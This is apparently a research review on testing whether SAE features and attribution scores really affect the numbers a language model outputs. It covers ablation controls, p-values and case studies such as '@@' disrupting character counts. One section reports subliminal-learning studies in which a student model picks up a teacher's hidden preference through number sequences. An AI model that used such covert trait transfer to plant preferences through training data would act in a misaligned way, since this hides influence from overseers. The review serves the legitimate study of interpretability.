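The graph's accuracy depends on the size of the intervention. When Li reduced a feature's activation by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19 to 25% of cases, and the ordinary graph's error was 0.017. So an arrow in the graph can be accurate for a small change to a feature but badly wrong about the effect of removing it.

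One would expect better predictions of the features to give better predictions of the output, but the opposite happened. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced the effect of the intervention on the choice between two verb forms:

| Prediction | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
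| Corrected graph | 0.285 |

The corrected graph did worse than predicting that nothing would happen, because a swap of features exaggerates what has changed in the model. In the example with three features, the encoder scores moved by at most 0.10, but a vector of length 2.05 replaced one of length 2.00. If their directions are perpendicular, the dictionary's reconstruction moves by √(2.00² + 2.05²) ≈ 2.9. In the model itself, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this movement, but Li's test kept the old error.

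The entering features accounted for only about 8% of the intervention's effect on the output. A feature can therefore appear or disappear in the next layer with little effect on the answer. If removing a verse feature makes a large-number feature appear, that would be weak evidence that the verse feature had been suppressing a judgement about size, since the large-number feature might already have been just below the cut-off.

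The same cut-off helps explain why graphs from different dictionaries disagree. Li trained several dictionaries on the same layers with different random seeds and expressed the features of one in terms of the features of another. This recovered 85% of the original graph when Li used all of the second dictionary's features, but only 47% when Li used just the selected ones. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the difference. Much of the apparent variation between dictionaries therefore comes from whether a feature falls just above or just below the cut-off.

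These results come from two very small models and depend heavily on the type of dictionary. Li also tested a ReLU dictionary, in which a feature's activation rises smoothly from zero. Removing a feature still moved others across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the change, and the ordinary graph's error was 0.075. Li did not test JumpReLU dictionaries, which could have a similar problem because their features' activations jump from zero to a threshold.

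For a shortlist of features, it is simpler to run the real intervention. On an A100 GPU, Li recalculated the next layer exactly for 48 interventions in 2.9 milliseconds, while predicting the results with the corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Activations alone cannot determine a score

Looking for features whose activations rise and fall with the answer avoids gradients but can also fail, as the earlier example of a value that equals 3 on every known prompt showed. The proof by Guo and colleagues covers the general case.

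Let F(x) be the output for activations x, and let x₁ be the activations on one of the observed prompts. Choose a vector ζ that is perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define a second model

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

On every observed prompt, the added term is zero, so F and G give the same outputs. If an intervention adds a vector u to the activations, its effect in G differs from its effect in F by ζ · u. If u points even slightly outside the space covered by the observed differences, we can choose ζ to make ζ · u arbitrarily large, with either sign, so the observations are compatible with any effect.

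This situation is normal. A set of n prompts gives at most n − 1 independent differences. Even the 1,280 comparisons in Transluce's experiment could cover at most 1,279 of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream at a single text position. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most 11 prompts, and almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside the space those prompts covered.

The proof applies to correlations, statistical tests, probes and Monitor's option of ranking neurons by activation. It doesn't apply to gradients, because they are calculated from the model, whose weights determine the slope in every direction. Guo and colleagues checked gradients and linear probes against ablations of SAE features in four combinations of model and dictionary. Among the ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in only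 17 to 35%.

If that accuracy held at the top of a ranking, about one or two scores at most in a list of 20 features would have the wrong sign. It might not hold there, because the highest-scoring features are more likely than average to have scores that are too high.

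## Can an unrelated concept really change which number comes out?

An unrelated feature can also get a high attribution score because its concept really changes the number. Researchers can test this without attribution by changing the context or the model's activations and watching the output. The concept could change the number by altering how the model interprets the input, by diverting attention from what the model should count, or by directly shifting the scores of number tokens. There is some evidence for each, but little of it comes from calculations with a correct answer.

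### Code symbols that disrupt a character count

The clearest case of diverted attention comes from Gurnee and colleagues' line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a wider range of texts, they found that the heads that count characters sometimes attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. "@@" is a delimiter in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the line break.

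Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of their "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line. Some of the heads' attention moved to "@@", which disrupted the prediction of a line break. If "@@" came 15 characters into the line, for example, a head that counted from there would reach 27 characters instead of 42. That would appear to leave 23 characters before the 50-character limit instead of 8, so a ten-character word would seem to fit.

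As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. The line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt, usually remained the top prediction. Only a few strings, including ">>", "}}" and "@@", disrupted this prediction substantially, and most of them were related to code or delimiters. The strings that diverted the counting heads' attention most also tended to change the prediction most.

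The control shows that not every odd pair of characters has this effect. But the link with attention is only a correlation, and all 180 strings went into one prompt. A stronger test would leave "@@" in place and restore the heads' original attention.

The illusion also works when the model is asked which of two pieces of text is shorter, regardless of the order of the options. If the text after "@@" is longer than the other option, the model chooses the other option as shorter, as we would expect if it measures only the text after "@@".

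"@@" has some relation to counting because it is a useful cue in git diffs, even though a feature labeled "git diffs" would look out of place in a list of causes for a line break in prose. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model misapplies what it has learned about diffs, so the illusion may involve misreading the input as well as diverted attention.

### Owls and the number 087

An unrelated preference can change the numbers a model writes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The student could learn this from the numbers only if the teacher's preference had changed them. However, the teacher was free to choose these numbers rather than having to calculate them.

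In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain animals and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. They told a model to love owls and asked for its favourite animal. The top answer was "owl", and the most likely number token was "087", which had also become more likely. They then told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to love the number 087, and "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals.

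The proposed cause is that the output layer has fewer dimensions than tokens, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. Moving the residual stream 5 units towards "owl" then raises the logit of "087" by 0.5. This multiplies the probability of "087" by 1.65 relative to that of a number whose vector is perpendicular to the one for "owl".

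Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, as one commenter under *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself cause overlaps that large. With the typical chance overlap of 0.016, the same move would make "087" only 8% more likely. Another commenter noted that the post never compared the output vectors of "owl" and "087".

Another problem with the Qwen results is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so "087" and "23" have no output vectors of their own. An overlap between two tokens' output vectors therefore can't explain these results in the way Zur and colleagues describe.

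### How much of the effect comes from the output layer?

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, made the missing comparison across 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1, which has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits. For each animal, the study tested whether the model was more likely to name the animal when told to love a number whose output vector was more similar to the animal's. The average correlation was 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Correlations of this size explain less than 4% of the variation in how likely the model was to name the animal.

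In two small Qwen models, scoring every digit of a three-digit number gave correlations of about −0.05. Averaging the scores per digit and pooling numbers of different lengths produced correlations of up to 0.23, but these disappeared when Velmurugan compared only numbers of equal length.

A concept may also raise the logits of many numbers together. *Was it owl a dream*, a post about one night's research on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, measured how much each number's logit changed when the model was told to love an animal. The logits of the most affected numbers all rose by about 9 for peacocks, while for octopuses even the number with the most favourable change fell by 0.06. Most of the variation was between animals, and the "entangled" numbers were simply the highest in each animal's distribution. An equal rise in the logits of all number tokens wouldn't change which number comes out. The author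 calls the results inconclusive.

Similar output vectors aren't sufficient either. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose output layers are almost identical (correlation 0.979). Telling the model to love a number made the animal paired with it more likely in 18 of 20 cases for the tuned version, but in only 1 of 20 for the base version. Perhaps the base model doesn't follow such instructions.

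Their evidence that the effect is widespread is weaker. They took the best of several numbers for each animal and compared it with an empty prompt, so part of the rise could come from the words "you love" rather than the number. They also report that the animal became more likely in 52 of 56 cases measured by ratio, but in 41 measured by difference. A ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above zero, so the two counts can't describe the same comparison.

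The strongest evidence that output vectors matter comes from Madl, who trained student models to copy a teacher's preference for one token while leaving that token out of the training loss. In Pythia-410M, the student still gave the token a probability of 0.49. Also leaving out the token's 100 nearest neighbours in the output layer reduced this to 0.03, but leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency instead made no difference.

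Madl then tested a preference for a digit, using number sequences that the teacher had generated. The student gave the digit a probability of 1.7%, about 110 times its starting value. Removing the overlap between the digit's output vector and those of its neighbours reduced the probability to zero, but a random edit of the same size did not. This shows that overlapping output vectors can change which number comes out. Most of the neighbours were other numbers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that an animal can change the number.

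### A vector for an animal changes the numbers

Entanglement doesn't seem to be the main explanation for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students still learned the preference from data without entangled tokens. That study traced the effect to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Zur and colleagues themselves found that the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano was still about 28% after they left out unlikely tokens, down from 60%.

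Both mechanisms may contribute. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied how preferences for particular answer letters transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking divergence tokens cut the transfer by a factor of four, and the geometry of entangled tokens predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

Blank and colleagues found that instructing a model to love an animal works much like adding a single vector to its residual stream. When they removed this vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough for the numbers to pass on the preference. This is the most direct evidence that a direction for an unrelated concept can change the numbers a model writes.

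The effect doesn't depend on what the direction means, though. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors and randomly chosen SAE features, and the students learned those vectors too. Steering the residual stream in almost any direction seems to affect the numbers, but the effect may be far too weak to notice in a single answer. The students in the animal experiments trained on 10,000 examples.

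### Irrelevant content in calculations

Early benchmarks suggested that a model's answer to a calculation is easy to disturb, even though having a correct answer should make it harder. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites a paper by Shi and colleagues titled *Large language models can be easily distracted by irrelevant context*.

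The evidence for some early claims about fragile reasoning has since weakened. GSM-Symbolic, another benchmark, tests whether models can solve school math problems after the names and numbers are changed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found that the changes had a statistically significant effect in only 8. The changed problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in accuracy in several cases. A benchmark that adds distractors therefore needs to keep the arithmetic equally hard.

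Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept each problem fixed and changed only what surrounded it. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On maths word problems, accuracy stayed fairly stable as the number of other problems in the prompt increased. It fell more when those problems had the same topic as the target problem but required a different operation.

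Other changes reduced accuracy more. Mixing the sentences of all the problems together lowered it from 90% to 55%, although the prompt contained the same information. Giving the model an additional keyword-counting task lowered accuracy from 88% to 82%, while asking the model to remember three words had no clear effect.

Results on Bangla problems also suggest that related details are the most harmful. In *DAGGER* (2026), the worst distractors were quantities belonging to people or things related to the problem's main subject. On one set of problems, distractors reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 percentage points. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added a single irrelevant number to each problem, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often used it in their reasoning and reached a wrong answer. The drops may be smaller in languages the models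 handle better.

These results fit the idea that a distractor changes how the model interprets the problem. A drop in accuracy alone could also come from diverted attention, but a model that uses an irrelevant number in its written reasoning has treated that number as part of the problem. This evidence suggests that a distant topic such as scripture should rarely disturb a calculation. Bible verses could be an exception when a model compares 9.8 and 9.11, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 even though 9.11 is the smaller number.

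Distractors affect newer and stronger models less, at least in logic problems. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding irrelevant rules reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 99.7% to 98.8% and GPT-5.4's from 98.1% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell further, from 85.9% to 76.6%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of the open models it tested were stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and that several made no errors even with 128.

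Recall seems to be more fragile. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked models when companies were founded, with and without irrelevant text. In one group of questions, with the text, GPT-5 got wrong half of those it had answered correctly without it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share was between 15% and 66%, depending on the group. The models often got these questions wrong even without the text, so some of their original correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

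### An irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it

People who see an arbitrary number before making an estimate tend to move their estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested language models for this effect with 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine, which included either a low or a high number. In the control prompts, they replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length in tokens.

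In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the high number raised the model's average estimate by 20% of the range of options, and the low number reduced it by 14%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were only 2% and 6%. The control makes this good evidence that the irrelevant number itself changes the answer. But the number was always one of the nine options, so the shifts may partly reflect a bias towards an option that had just appeared.

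Owusu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible, scoring the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks by their effect on the logit difference between the correct option and the irrelevant number. They then tested the ranking much as *Matryoshka Attribution* did, keeping only the highest-ranked connections from the control run and taking everything else from the run with the irrelevant number.

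This preserved 92 to 97% of the difference between the two runs, averaged over different numbers of connections kept. Results were less consistent when few connections were kept. With only the top 5% and a low number in the prompt, the figure was 92% for the base Qwen model but 41% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers, so the model seems to process both in similar ways.

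### No study connects the effect to labeled features

An earlier study of anchoring, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), attributed the effect to parts of the prompt and did not examine the model's internals. The studies that did look inside models each leave out a different step:

| Study | Change to the prompt | Change inside the model | Feature labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Added "@@" | None for the illusion | Not linked to the illusion |
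| Owusu and colleagues | Added an irrelevant number | Replaced activations along connections | None |
| Blank and colleagues | Told the model to love an animal | Added or removed one vector | None for the animal vectors |
| Meng and colleagues | None | Switched off 500 neurons | Yes |

None of them shows both that changing an unrelated concept in the prompt activates a feature with a matching label and that this feature then changes the number.

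An attribution tool that holds attention patterns fixed would also miss a git-diff feature that only diverts the counting heads' attention to "@@". A high score from such a tool must therefore come from the feature's other effects, such as directly changing the scores of number tokens, and not from diverted attention.

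## How can one test whether a feature really affects a number?

Suppose a model correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95, and an attribution tool ranks a feature labeled "cooking" third among the causes. The feature and its numbers below are invented. Its score could come from a wrong label, overlapping directions or a fault in the dictionary, an inaccurate estimate, or a real effect of cooking on the answer. It takes a series of tests to tell these explanations apart.

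| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Score the difference between two plausible numbers | A push towards numbers in general |
| 2. Change the numbers in the sum, then the topic | Hidden arithmetic, if the effect ignores the numbers, or an influence of cooking, if it ignores the topic |
| 3. Ablate the feature and some matched controls | An inaccurate score, or damage that any ablation would do |
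| 4. Repeat with average and patched values | An effect of the value zero itself |
| 5. Test new prompts with varied answers | A general preference for some kinds of answer |
| 6. Repeat with a second dictionary or with neurons | A fault of the first dictionary |
| 7. Correct for the number of features tested | A lucky find |

### Score a difference, then change the sum

The tool gave the cooking feature a score of 1.8 on the logit of "95". On two plausible wrong answers, "85" and "94", the feature scores 1.7 and 0.6. It contributes only 0.1 to the choice of 95 over 85, but 1.2 to the choice of 95 over 94. If it scored about 1.8 on every number, it would only favour numbers in general. The best wrong answers to compare against are those the model gives on similar sums.

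The next step is to change the numbers in the sum. If the feature also favours 65 over 64 for 26 + 39, it may handle sums of a 6 and a 9. If it favours 95 over 94 for every sum, it isn't adding. One can then keep the sum fixed and put it in a recipe, a tax form or a football report. If cooking really influences the answer, its effect should be strongest in the recipe.

A feature's activation may change with the sum even if the model doesn't use that information, so checking for such a change isn't enough. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this problem and its opposite in a 12-layer vision model that counts black shapes. In one test, they copied the middle-layer activation at shape A's position from an image with shapes A and B to an image with only A. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. Probes could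 not read the count accurately from positions like this one, although the activation there affected the model's answer.

In the last layers, probes read the count from the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. This is presumably because the count had already reached the separate summary position from which the model gives its answer. Probes could read the count there from the middle layers onwards, although patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang saw these patterns in one small model, across 20 pairs of images. With more than two shapes, patching often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it.

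### Ablate the feature and compare it with matched features

Attribution is a reasonable way to choose which features to ablate. On tasks that included addition and subtraction, Guo and colleagues found that ablating features with high attributions had a larger average effect on new prompts than ablating features whose activations correlated with the answer. A reliability score can also help identify which attributions most need checking.

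Removing any active feature disturbs the model somewhat, so the result should be compared with the effect of removing other features. Removing equally active features with scores near zero shows how much damage ablation does in general. Removing features with equal activity and equal scores but other labels, such as "football" or "tax law", shows whether the cooking label matters.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated SAE features tied to a single token, which should lower that token's logit. They compared the effect with that of ablating control features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two. Across several models and dictionaries, ablating the single-token features lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The average drop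 was 0.52 for number and digit features, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns. An unrelated feature that moves a number's logit by 0.5 therefore has about as much effect as a typical digit feature.

Matched controls can also show how weak a result is. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes ablating 26 features that seemed to help Llama-3.3-70B correct itself. The self-correction rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing features matched for frequency and size of activation raised it to 4.2%. The direction of the change supports the claim, but removing the control features alone moved the rate by 0.4 points, and there were only three control sets.

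### Zero, average and patched values

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that the result of an intervention depends on the replacement value and how one measures the output. Suppose the cooking feature activates at about 5 on every sum. Setting it to zero might disrupt the model's recognition that the prompt is a sum, while setting it to its average over sums would change almost nothing. An effect that appears only when the feature is set to zero is therefore poor evidence that it helps to choose 95. Patching in the feature's activation from 36 + 58 is a more specific test, because that prompt differs from the original by only one digit.

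Patching and ablation can give different results even when both work as intended. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one of several components can change a decision even when ablating any one of them cannot. For example, suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a logit difference, for a total of −1. Setting one to zero leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching in a value of +1 from another prompt gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the answer changes. The component can therefore change the answer, even though the answer doesn't depend on it alone.

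### Sign errors show why correct answers belong in the test

Across the test prompts, the correct answer should sometimes be the larger number and sometimes the smaller, and its length and position should vary. Otherwise, a tendency to pick short numbers can look like correct arithmetic, as in Transluce's decimal comparisons. The prompts should also include problems the model already solves, because an intervention that fixes errors may break correct answers just as often.

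*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integrals. Sometimes a model did all the arithmetic correctly but got the answer wrong because it wrote one wrong plus or minus sign. At every layer, the researchers calculated the lead of each sign the model wrote, which is that sign's logit minus the logit of the opposite sign. For 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network.

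They then found a direction in the residual stream that favours a minus sign and subtracted it at the late layers that contributed most to the lead. On new problems, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the models' mistaken minus signs, though the 93% is 13 signs out of 14. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923, so the effect was specific to the minus direction.

Phi-4, the model with the most consistently late peaks, was the hardest to change. Only about 4% of its wrong minus signs flipped on either task. About 15 of its layers write the sign, and its median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages lowered that lead by only 1.34 logits, so locating the layers responsible for the error didn't give control over it.

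Even where the intervention worked, it changed correct answers as well as mistakes. On Llama's determinants, it flipped 35% of the wrong minus signs and 95% of the correct ones. It changed none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction seems to represent "minus" rather than "mistake". Testing only errors would have made the intervention look like a partial repair. It also flipped 29 of 68 wrong plus signs, which is harder to explain, because weakening "minus" should have made those less likely to flip.

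The study's measure of location is imprecise. Correct signs also mostly peaked late, as did the signs in plain subtraction problems, so a late peak is weak evidence about errors in particular. Knowing more precisely how each model writes the sign might give more control.

### How ablation itself can mislead

Ablating a single feature can understate its influence, because other features may have the same effect and later components may compensate for the loss. In most of the models that Agarwal and colleagues studied, removing the sign direction from any single layer barely changed the lead. Removing it from five layers together lowered Llama's lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. If removing the cooking feature has no effect, it is worth removing it together with features that push in the same direction and comparing the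 result with that of removing random groups of the same size.

Ablation can also create an effect that the feature doesn't normally have. In an example adapted from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), one coordinate of the residual stream tracks the sum, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read a second coordinate, but it is zero on every normal prompt. A feature with direction (1, 1)/√2 is then active whenever the first coordinate is positive. If the two coordinates are (2, 0), removing the feature leaves (1, −1), and the −1 can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't use on normal prompts. Setting either coordinate to zero by itself would change nothing, which shows that the ablation created the effect.

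*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range, sometimes harmlessly. To see when this matters, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden routes into four language models that were inactive on all the test prompts but could be activated by an intervention. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations from normal did worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions depended on a hidden route. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was enough to change the answer through a hidden route, while genuine changes often needed a larger one.

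The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. With patching and other standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen applied the same check to their hidden routes, it detected 80 to 94% of the successes that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that combined normal values in an unusual way. They didn't test arithmetic or setting features to zero, so the risk for number features is unknown.

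Removing many units at once can also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the units' labels. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 logit on average, with a standard deviation of 2 logits across prompts. If the lead is normally distributed, the model is right 69% of the time. Removing units that supply half the variance but none of the average lead reduces the standard deviation to 1.41 logits and raises accuracy to 76%, whatever the units' labels.

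This kind of noise reduction is unlikely to explain the Bible-verse result. Halving the variance would raise accuracy only from Transluce's 55% to about 57%, and reaching 76% would require removing about 97% of the variance. The neurons that Transluce removed probably also pushed towards the wrong answer on average.

A control set should match the features under study in the amount removed as well as the number of units. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds such sets by adding random features to each set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is a vector about as long as that of the features under study.

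### Try another dictionary

A second dictionary can expose a fault in the first, but even a sound feature may have no close counterpart in the second. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different random seeds for each of three combinations of image model, layer and dictionary size. Li separately removed each sampled feature and its closest match in another SAE. The pair agreed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature.

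Between 12% and 70% of pairs agreed, depending on the combination, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. Agreement between two dictionaries is therefore good evidence that an effect isn't just an accident of training, but disagreement is only weak evidence that it is. To find a counterpart for the cooking feature, one should compare what the features add to the layer's activations. In Li's tests, predictions of whether a pair would agree were wrong at most 1.3% of the time with this method, and up to 3.4% of the time when based only on the features' directions.

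How a dictionary was trained also matters. On Gemma-3-1B, Cho and colleagues found that removing single-token features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with one family of dictionaries and in 18 of 25 with another. Testing neurons instead avoids these differences, but a polysemantic neuron may have several effects at once.

### Correct for the number of features

A 2009 brain-imaging study used a dead salmon to show that testing thousands of locations can produce false positives. As *Go Figure* (2025) explains, the study's message was that researchers should correct for the number of tests. The same applies to testing features. If 20 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, a researcher who tests them all will find one false effect on average.

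Matched controls provide a simple test. If B controls are available and r of them have an effect at least as large as the feature's, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

The p-value is the probability that a feature would rank as high as it does among the controls if it were no different from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calculates p-values the same way to compare explanations of a trained network with explanations of random ones. With 40 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/41, or 0.024. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested, which gives 0.0025 for 20 features. A p-value that low requires at least 399 controls.

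Testing more features also requires more prompts. Suppose each run gives a result between 0 and 1, such as whether ablation changed the answer. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the number of runs needed for the average to be within ε of its true value, with an error probability of δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both 0.05, the formula gives 738 runs. Dividing δ by 20 to allow for 20 features raises this to 1,337 runs per feature, and allowing for 10,000 features raises it only to 2,580. The formula assumes that the researcher chooses n in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks good increases the risk of a false discovery, so Asiaee also describes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

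Another approach is to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method creates a fake copy with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the real and fake features together. Let W be the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of the fake's. If a feature has no connection to the outcome, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features below −t gives an estimate of the false discoveries above t. To limit false discoveries to 10%, the method chooses the lowest t for which

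(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, the method selected 129, or 25%, with t = 0.158. On average, at most about 13 of the 129 selected features should be false discoveries.

That guarantee depends on how well the fakes imitate the real activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although many SAE features are exactly zero on most texts. The other 75% of features, which he describes as noise or spurious correlations, may include some with real connections, because a method that limits false discoveries can also miss true ones. He acknowledges that the method finds associations and doesn't establish causes. It could help researchers choose features for a study of numbers,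 but it can't replace ablation.

### Four possible results for the cooking feature

Suppose the researcher has tested the cooking feature, whose score for 95 over 94 was 1.2. Each column below shows the results that one explanation might produce. The values are the feature's contribution to the first number's lead over the second, measured by setting the feature to its average.

| Test | Wrong label | Overlap or dictionary fault | Inaccurate score | Real effect of cooking |
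|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, 95 over 94 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 26 + 39, 65 over 64 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 36 + 58, 95 over 94 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 36 + 59 in a recipe, 95 over 94 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 36 + 59, closest match in a second dictionary | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose also that 399 control features, equally active but with scores near zero, have an average effect of 0.1 on the choice of 95 over 94, and none has an effect above 0.6. If the tested feature has an effect of 1.1, its p-value is 1/400, which is just low enough when testing 20 features. If its effect is 0.1, it is no larger than the controls' average, so the score was wrong.

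If the cooking label is wrong, the feature makes the correct answer more likely when the last digits are 6 and 9 and has no effect on 36 + 58, whatever the topic. In that case, the feature adds numbers, and its label probably comes from recipes with similar sums. If cooking has a real effect, the feature makes 95 and 65 more likely even when the correct answer is 94, perhaps because cooking times and oven temperatures are often multiples of five. This effect doubles in a recipe, but the effects of equally high-scoring features for football or tax law should not.

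If overlap is the cause, the feature favours 95 and not 65, which has no obvious connection with cooking. Its effect also doubles in a recipe, because the label is accurate and the feature is more active there. The effect disappears in the second dictionary, so the overlap probably came from the first dictionary. If the effect had remained, the overlap would more likely be in the model itself. A new set of sums with answers of different sizes and lengths would then show whether the pattern holds.

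### Which steps are cheap, and which do researchers skip?

One backward pass from a logit difference scores every feature at once. Changing the sum or topic takes little more compute. Ablating one feature on 738 prompts takes 738 runs, and repeating this with average and patched values triples the number. Matched controls take the most compute, since 399 of them on the same prompts would need almost 295,000 more runs. Far fewer prompts are enough if the effect is large. Using a second dictionary takes little work if someone has already published one for the same layer.

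Researchers often skip tests that could prove them wrong. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none fully tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three had partial checks. They chose the papers by hand, and only one person assessed them. They also report that none of 30 papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but this figure means little because the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

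The sign-error study shows that stricter tests are practical. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the new problems. Of the 29 predictions, 23 were correct, including one that the intervention would fail in Phi-4, and the researchers reported the six that were wrong.
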